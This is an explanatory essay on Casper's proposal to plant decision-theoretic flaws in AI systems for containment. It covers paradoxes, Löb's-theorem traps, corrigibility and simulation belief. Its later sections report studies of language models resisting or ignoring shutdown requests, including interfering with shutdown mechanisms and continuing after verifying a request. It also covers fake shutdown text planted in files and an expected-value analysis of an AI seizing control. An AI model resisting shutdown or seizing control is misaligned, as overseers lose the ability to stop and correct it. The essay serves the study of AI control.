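$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^k}\,2^k = 1+1+1+\dots = \infty$$

An agent whose utility is proportional to money would pay any finite price for a ticket. If it paid $1,000,000, it would have about one chance in 524,000 of getting its money back. After playing, it would give up its winnings and pay a fee to play again, because any winnings are finite and a new ticket has infinite expected value.

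A limit on the prizes an adversary can pay protects the agent only if the agent is completely certain the bank is finite. If the bank holds 2^30 dollars, a little over a billion, a ticket is worth only $31. But even a one-in-a-trillion chance of the unlimited game has infinite expected value.

This flaw is probably not subtle. If any remote possibility of an infinite payoff outweighs every ordinary consideration, the agent will also have trouble with ordinary choices, and its designers should notice.

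Casper also describes procrastination paradoxes, in which an agent keeps putting off collecting a reward. In one, the player again starts with $2 and may stop before any toss and keep the winnings. Heads triples the winnings, while tails on toss *k* wipes them out and costs the player a further *k* dollars.

| Plan | Average result | Chance of collecting |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | $2.00 | 1 |
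| Stop after 1 heads | $2.50 | 1 in 2 |
| Stop after 2 heads | $3.50 | 1 in 4 |
| Stop after 10 heads | $113.34 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Never stop | −$2.00 | 0 |

Each plan is worse than the same plan with one more toss, so there is no best place to stop. An agent that keeps comparing "stop now" with "toss once more, then stop" will always toss, and tails will eventually come up. It could avoid the loss by choosing any stopping point in advance and keeping to it. If it can't commit but foresees that it would never stop, it should take the $2 and leave.

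The trap can also arise without chance. Casper imagines a store of utility that doubles at every step but needs a fixed amount of upkeep. Waiting another step always looks better than using the store, so the agent maintains it forever and never uses it.

Discounting sometimes prevents this. If heads multiplies the winnings by *α*, one more toss multiplies their expected value by *α*/2, while a discount factor *γ* multiplies it by *γ* for the delay. Leaving aside the small penalty for tails, the agent keeps tossing when

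$$\gamma\,\frac{\alpha}{2}>1$$

In the tripling game, the expected value stays infinite for any discount factor *γ* above 2/3, so an agent with *γ* = 0.99 would still be vulnerable. The ordinary St. Petersburg game only doubles the winnings, so any discounting makes its expected value finite. At *γ* = 0.99, with one toss per time step, a ticket is worth $99. But discounting has no effect if the adversary runs all the tosses within a single time step.

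Bounded utility is a more reliable defence. If the agent values each dollar equally up to $1,000 and places no value on further dollars, a St. Petersburg ticket is worth about $11 to it. In the tripling game, the agent stops after six heads, with $1,458, because it has nothing to gain from another toss and could lose money it values.

Casper proposes that reinforcement-learning methods that estimate discounted future reward could implant the flaw, because these estimates may not converge when rewards grow faster than the discount shrinks them. But a learner's observed average reward is always finite. Over a million plays, the St. Petersburg game typically pays about $20 per play, and a learner that never stopped in the tripling game would record only losses. The flaw seems more likely in a system that calculates values from the rules of a game and has no upper limit on utility.

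### Two envelopes

Someone hands an agent two sealed envelopes, each holding at least $8, and tells it that one holds twice as much as the other. The agent picks one at random. Let *X* be the amount in it. The other envelope holds either 2*X* or *X*/2, and if each is equally likely, its expected contents are

$$\tfrac12(2X)+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac X2\right)=\tfrac54X$$

Since *X* is at least $8, switching appears to gain at least $2, so the agent will pay $1 to switch. The same reasoning applies to the new envelope. After ten switches, the agent has paid $10 and holds the envelope it started with.

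Casper attributes this to an aversion to subjective priors, meaning a refusal to assign probabilities to something one knows nothing about. On this account, an agent with no prior over the sums can't see that the size of *X* affects how likely it is to hold the smaller one.

This diagnosis looks wrong, because an agent that assigns probability 1/2 to each ratio at every value of *X* is using a very specific prior, and an impossible one. For the two ratios to be equally likely at $16, the pairs ($8, $16) and ($16, $32) must be equally likely, and the same argument applies at $32, $64 and every further doubling. No probability distribution can make infinitely many pairs equally likely, just as none can make every positive whole number equally likely. The rule also contradicts what the agent has been told, because an envelope with $10 in it can't be the larger one when the minimum is $8.

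If the prior covers only finitely many pairs of amounts, always switching envelopes gains nothing on average. Suppose the envelopes hold either ($8, $16) or ($16, $32), with equal probability. Switching from an $8 envelope gains $8, switching from a $16 envelope gains $4 on average, and switching from a $32 envelope loses $16. These cases have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the average gain is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0.

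An agent that actually refused to assign a prior would do equally well. Frequentists, who treat probabilities as long-run frequencies, regard the two sums as fixed but unknown amounts, *a* and 2*a*. The only random event is the agent's pick, so switching gains *a* half the time and loses *a* half the time. Casper accepts that a prior-averse agent could reach the right answer this way, or by noticing that the envelopes are symmetrical, but worries that it might reach both the right answer and the wrong one and become inconsistent.

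The puzzle still arises for some agents that use legitimate priors. Suppose the smaller sum is $8 with probability 1/3, and each doubling of it is two-thirds as likely as the one before. If the agent's envelope contains an amount *X* of $16 or more, the other envelope is larger with probability 0.4, so its expected contents are 0.4 × 2*X* + 0.6 × *X*/2 = 1.1*X*. If *X* is $8, the other envelope is certainly larger. Switching therefore appears to gain more than $1 on average, whatever the value of *X*, but only because the expected contents of both envelopes are infinite. As Casper notes, such cases reduce to a kind of St. Petersburg problem.

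The suggested way to implant the aversion is to train a system on frequentist textbooks and on problems where frequentists and Bayesians reach very different conclusions. A system that learned those lessons correctly would treat the sums as fixed and refuse to pay. If it instead learned to assign a probability of 1/2 wherever it was ignorant, it would make poor estimates in many ordinary problems, and the flaw would be much easier to notice.

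### Proofs about one's own actions

The last candidate depends on a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 about formal systems at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X. A consistent system therefore can't prove this if-then claim for every statement X.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how this can make an agent choose $5 over $10. The agent knows its own source code and that of its environment. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". The argument runs as follows:

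1. Suppose P is provable. With enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent gets $5.
3. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in standard logic an if-then statement with a false first part counts as true.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this, since it knows its own code.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent eventually finds the proof and takes the $5.

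This spurious proof is logically valid, and thinking for longer doesn't help. An agent that checks short proofs first will take the $10 in this simple case, but the spurious proof can be the shortest one when the environment is harder to predict. Demski and Garrabrant add that uncertainty often doesn't help either. For example, an agent might believe it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then expect turning right to lead to disaster, so it would always turn left.

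The usual remedy is the chicken rule, which makes an agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. Step 1 then fails, because a proof that the agent will take the $5 would make it take the $10. As long as its logic is consistent, the agent never finds such a proof and never has to act on the rule.

The troll bridge is a problem for agents with this kind of protection. In *Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski credits the result to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can wade through a stream for a payoff of 0 or cross a bridge for +10. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as having inconsistent logic. The agent takes whichever action has the highest payoff it can prove. It reasons:

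1. Suppose I can prove that crossing gives −10, and I cross anyway.
2. I only cross if I have proved that crossing gives a better payoff, so I must have proved two contradictory payoffs.
3. My logic is then inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and I get −10.
4. So if I can prove that crossing gives −10, it really does.
5. By Löb's theorem, I can prove that crossing gives −10. I take the stream.

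Caution is defensible here, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove its own logic consistent. But Demski gives a second version in which the agent weighs probabilities and should be able to accept a small risk. It still refuses to cross, even if the penalty for an explosion is only 0.000001 and it started out thinking an explosion very unlikely. One kind of learning agent could cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, then discover the proof and stop crossing.

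In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes a repair that separates two ways of judging an action. The conditional expectation is what the agent would believe after adding "I cross" to its knowledge. The counterfactual expectation is what the agent thinks would happen if it crossed. Demski argues that the two should agree in real situations, because otherwise someone could construct a Dutch book against the agent, but that the agent shouldn't calculate one from the other. Then, inside the hypothetical at step 1, the agent could still value crossing at +10 despite the proof. It would cross for a good reason, so step 2 would fail, and so would the rest of the argument.

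Casper describes the repair as adopting a subjective theory of counterfactuals, which lets the two expectations differ. Demski rejects the permissive form of that theory because of the Dutch book, and wants extra constraints that make the expectations converge as the agent learns. Demski had not yet constructed such a theory.

Another approach has agents learn from experience. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) studies agents that face a long series of choices and keep testing any strategy that promises more than they expect to get. It proves that if one option guarantees a given payoff, and the agent can readily identify that option, the agent's average reward eventually reaches at least that payoff. In a repeated five-and-ten problem, such an agent would eventually take the $10 almost every time. The guarantee holds only in the long run,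 so an adversary could still exploit the agent in early rounds or in a one-off dilemma.

Both traps make strong assumptions about the agent. The five-and-ten trap needs an agent that knows its own code, searches long enough for proofs about its actions, and treats a bare if-then statement as a forecast of what an action would cause. The troll bridge needs an agent that accepts every proof it finds, judges an action by adding it to what it knows, and follows something like the chicken rule. It also needs a troll that can read the agent's reasons. Limited computing power isn't a sufficient defence, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited memory and speed. Readers of *pitfalls with proofs*, Casper's plain-language account of the two traps, asked whether an agent could escape by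 following proofs only 99.9% of the time. Casper replied that this can block the arguments but is an ad hoc fix.

No trained system is known to meet these conditions. Demski notes that a typical reinforcement-learning agent does no logical reasoning about itself, and will keep crossing the bridge if it starts out optimistic enough. A language model can write proofs, but nothing in its design forces it to act on a proof about its own behaviour. Casper suggests implanting the flaw by teaching a system the relevant views about proofs and counterfactuals, but concedes that the flaw may not last. Teaching could also change a model's statements about these views without changing how it makes choices. Demski and Garrabrant study such agents because nobody can yet explain precisely how a reasoner that is part of the world should work out what its other options would lead to, not because they worry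 that future machines will fail in this way.

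## Planting weaknesses on purpose for safety

If an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend, a flaw that works against those goals could help people contain it. In a summary table, Casper marks three of the nine candidates as promising for this: corrigibility, the belief that one may be in a simulation, and logical traps based on Löb's theorem. The other six, which Casper considers much less useful, work by leading a system into bad bets.

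### Accepting shutdown

Casper counts corrigibility as an Achilles Heel because a system usually can't achieve much of its current goal once it is off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set five conditions for a system with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent the press.
3. It doesn't try to cause the press.
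4. It builds other agents, including successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

One way to meet these conditions is to compensate the system for shutting down, but the size of the reward matters. Suppose an agent will earn 10 from its normal goal if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50% chance that someone will. It can give up 1 of the 10 to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. The table shows the expected value of each choice.

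| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 18 | 14.0 | 9.9 | 17.1 |

The agent prevents the button press if the reward for it is too low and causes the press if the reward is too high. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent might deliberately do harm to get people to press the button. The agent leaves the button alone when the reward is close to what it would have earned without the press, and the match has to be closer when the button is easier to influence.

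Koen Holtman devised a version of this method that meets all five conditions, but Casper notes that it can fail if the agent or anything else can alter the agent's utility function. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can meet all five conditions in every environment where the agent can rewire its own rewards. The paper proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after the safety rewards.

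Another approach is to use a trigger that the agent can't influence. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed interruptions that come from outside the agent's learned policy and switch it to a different one. Frequent interruptions can stop the agent from exploring enough to learn its task, so Orseau and Armstrong suggest interrupting at random, with a probability that approaches certainty, but then developers can't schedule interruptions during training.

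Developers can also leave the agent uncertain about its reward. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues study a robot whose goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, though it is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, propose the act and let the human switch it off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. Suppose the act is worth +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0. A reliable human would switch the robot off only when the act was bad, so proposing it first has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8.

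If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the act is good or bad, deferring is worth

$$0.7(1-e)\times 4-0.3e\times 6=2.8-4.6e$$

This falls below 1.0 when the human errs more than about 39% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. (In their own model, people err mostly when little is at stake.)

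The robot also tolerates less human error when it is more confident that the act is good. If it put the chance of harm at 5% instead of 30%, it would stop deferring once the human erred more than about 7% of the time. If it were certain that the act was good, any human error would make it stop deferring. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot facing an error-prone human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty about the wrong things doesn't help, and Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that programmers' errors in the reward model can remove the incentive to obey shutdown commands.

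### Is accepting shutdown a flaw?

When the robot in the off-switch game defers, it makes the best choice by its own standards. Casper concedes in a footnote that reward uncertainty doesn't strictly fit the definition of an Achilles Heel, because it doesn't work against the agent's true reward. The same seems true of compensating rewards, since an agent that is fully compensated for shutting down loses nothing by it. Shutdown is a loss only in terms of the agent's normal goal, and developers built the agent to pursue the compensating reward as well.

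*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that capable agents will accept shutdown by default. It proves that, under certain conditions, agents that prefer their shutdown button pressed or unpressed will try to cause or prevent a press accordingly. Agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. More patient agents will give up more now to influence whether the button is pressed later.

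One of Thornley's conditions is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it has tampered with the button. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that some natural solutions do without this condition. He describes a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. An agent could likewise care about doing what people ask. Accepting shutdown would then be one of its goals, and there would be no flaw to exploit.

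### Whether current models accept shutdown

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work, mostly on coding tasks, and tested how seven models responded. The models could check whether each request came from an authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% to 3.6% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway, often saying they wanted to finish the work.

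When the models did the same command-line tasks with no way to check who had sent the request, Qwen's rate rose to 47.5% and Claude Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%. The researchers also planted fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored genuine requests, stopped for 26 of 32 fakes, while Qwen stopped for none. Obedience is an exploitable weakness in this setting because anyone who can get text in front of an obedient model can stop it.

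Other experiments found much more resistance. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told not to. But Thorstad points out that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Much of the resistance therefore seems to come from unclear or unverifiable instructions, though this can't explain why some models kept working after confirming a request.

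### The belief that one may be in a simulation

The simulation idea comes from Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2003 that people may be living in a computer simulation. Casper also draws on Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* for the idea that the same suspicion could restrain an AI, because a system that thinks simulators might shut it down for misbehaving has, in effect, an off switch it can't disable.

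How well this works depends on the system's goal. Suppose an agent can either cooperate with people or seize control, and it thinks there is a 10% chance that it is in a simulation. If it seizes control in the real world, it gets everything it wants, but in a simulation, the simulators shut it down and it gets nothing.

| Agent's goal | Value of cooperating | Value of seizing control, if real | Expected value of seizing control | Belief in simulation needed for restraint |
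|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly satisfiable | 0.95 | 1 | 0.90 | Above 5% |
| As many paperclips as possible | 1 million | 1 trillion | 900 billion | Above 99.9999% |

The first agent cooperates because it has little more to gain. The second seizes control unless it is almost certain that it is in a simulation, so the belief does little to restrain the kind of agent people most need to contain.

The calculation also assumes that the agent values what happens in a simulation as much as what happens in reality. An agent that cared only about real paperclips would plan as if it were in the real world, because nothing it did in a simulation would matter to it. The physicist Stephen Holler makes a related objection in proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI*. The article describes an open letter in which Alexey Turchin, a Russian transhumanist, asks a future AI how it can be sure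 that humans aren't testing it in a simulation. Holler replies that an AI that took humans to be mere code would have no compelling reason to spare them.

Casper suggests encouraging the belief by telling a system that developers simulate systems like it before running them for real. This needn't be a lie, since developers already test models in made-up situations, and there is some evidence about how models behave when they notice. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) partly distinguished tests from ordinary use by reading the internal activity of six models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say that it might be in a test. In some cases, this made the model more likely to misbehave when given a tempting opportunity. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*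 (2026) cites other work in which models that mention being tested often behave more safely.

This is encouraging for simulational belief, but if a model behaves well because it suspects a test, developers can't learn from that behaviour what it would do without the suspicion. They therefore have reason to remove the belief that Casper would plant.

Casper also warns that an agent's belief that it is in a simulation could fade if no simulator ever intervenes. Suppose the agent starts 50% confident in this belief and expects simulators to intervene visibly on 1% of days. After 100 uneventful days, its confidence falls to about 27%, and after a year to about 2.5%. An agent that expected intervention only after misbehaviour would learn nothing from uneventful days on which it behaved well, but it could test the belief by misbehaving in small ways.

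### How well implanted beliefs last

Developers can already implant some false beliefs quite deeply. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tens of thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if a false claim were true. The models used the claims in related tasks and usually defended them over several rounds of argument with another model. Their belief weakened only slightly when they were told that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles.

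Implanted beliefs were more fragile when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A system's belief that it may be in a simulation doesn't contradict basic knowledge, so it may be one of the easier beliefs to implant. But to be as stable as Casper requires, a planted belief would have to survive further training as well as argument.

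A model can also be made to believe false claims without separate training for each one, but the beliefs are weaker. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one small model to believe whatever claims appeared in a marked part of its prompt. It gave up these beliefs under pressure more often than models trained on each claim separately. One use they suggest for implanted beliefs is convincing a model that it is not being tested, which is nearly the opposite of Casper's proposal.

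### Containment by bad bets

An adversary could in principle use any of the other six flaws to drain a dangerous system of money or computing power. The first of Casper's two objections is that this works only if the system follows the rules of the game. An agent in Newcomb's problem is supposed to choose between the boxes, but a powerful one could steal the million dollars. Casper suggests rewarding the system for following the rules, and argues that this would be simpler than giving it human-compatible goals in general. But developers who could make a powerful system reliably follow rules could include a rule to stop when asked, and would then have little need for a planted weakness.

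Casper's second objection is that people could offer a system an ordinary reward for giving up resources, instead of tricking it with an infinite payoff that never arrives. This objection seems less convincing. The reward has to be worth more to the system than the resources it gives up, and people may have nothing valuable enough to offer a system with unlimited goals. A money pump can take the same resources a little at a time, and the people running it can even make a profit.

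The logical traps don't depend on bets. Casper suggests that people could use them to steer a system towards an action or, as in the troll bridge problem, away from one. But no trained system is known to reason in a way that would make it vulnerable to them.

Soares and colleagues object to this whole approach. They think it unwise to build a system that would resist its creators if it could, because a smarter system may find a way around any barrier. They compare the approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil.

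### Self-repair and successors

A planted flaw is useful only while it lasts. Casper identifies two main threats, which are that the system might learn about the flaw and correct it, or might build another system without it. A system could learn about its flaws from the decision theory literature, including Casper's paper. But learning about a flaw doesn't always lead a system to correct it. A CDT agent can understand Newcomb's problem perfectly and still take both boxes, because it considers that the right choice.

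Casper argues that an agent using any useful decision theory will recognise the theory's mistakes when deciding whether to keep it. For example, Casper expects an EDT agent to switch to CDT if it can do so before facing the smoking lesion problem. This seems wrong if the correlation between smoking and the lesion also holds for agents that switch. Switching would lead the agent to smoke, which would be evidence that it had the lesion, so an EDT agent would decide against switching.

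CDT is a better example, because a CDT agent that can rewrite itself before a predictor examines it will become a one-boxer. But the new version will still take both boxes if the prediction was made before the rewrite, because rewriting itself can't affect a prediction that already exists.

Casper exempts simulational belief and some forms of corrigibility from the threat posed by successors. An agent that defers because it is unsure what people want has the same reason to build successors that defer. An agent that fears simulators would expect them to punish misbehaviour by its successors too. Other corrigible systems could satisfy Casper's version of the fourth condition and still build a successor that ignores the switch, because that version forbids only using subagents to influence the switch. The original condition, from Soares and colleagues, rules this out.

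### Reception

One reader of *The Achilles Heel Hypothesis for AI*, Casper's post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, proposed "philosophical landmines" in the comments. These are puzzles, such as whether the AI is real or merely possible, that are simple to state but could trap a hostile AI in endless computation. Turchin also proposes them in the letter to a future AI. Another reader replied that an AI vulnerable to such puzzles would probably get stuck on them without human help, and that systems the puzzles don't impede are both more worrying and more plausible. The first reader accepted that landmines were a last resort with perhaps a 0.1% chance of working, but added that an AI immune to all of them would be very stable, and so more likely to keep whatever good goals it had.

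Casper was sympathetic to using Achilles Heels for containment, but thought that "bribes of reward" would be simpler for some of them. When asked what was hardest about writing the paper, Casper mentioned "trying and failing" to find interesting new ways to use most of the flaws for containment.

The security expert Bruce Schneier reposted the abstract without comment in *Research on AI in Adversarial Settings* (2023). In the 34 comments on the post, one reader brought up the amateur who beat a top Go program. Another compared the flaws to optical illusions and argued that any thinker with limited computing power has to take shortcuts that sometimes fail. Much of the discussion then moved on to other topics.

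Few scholarly works seem to cite Casper's paper. Thornley and Thorstad both frame the shutdown problem around the work of Soares and colleagues, which appeared five years before Casper's.
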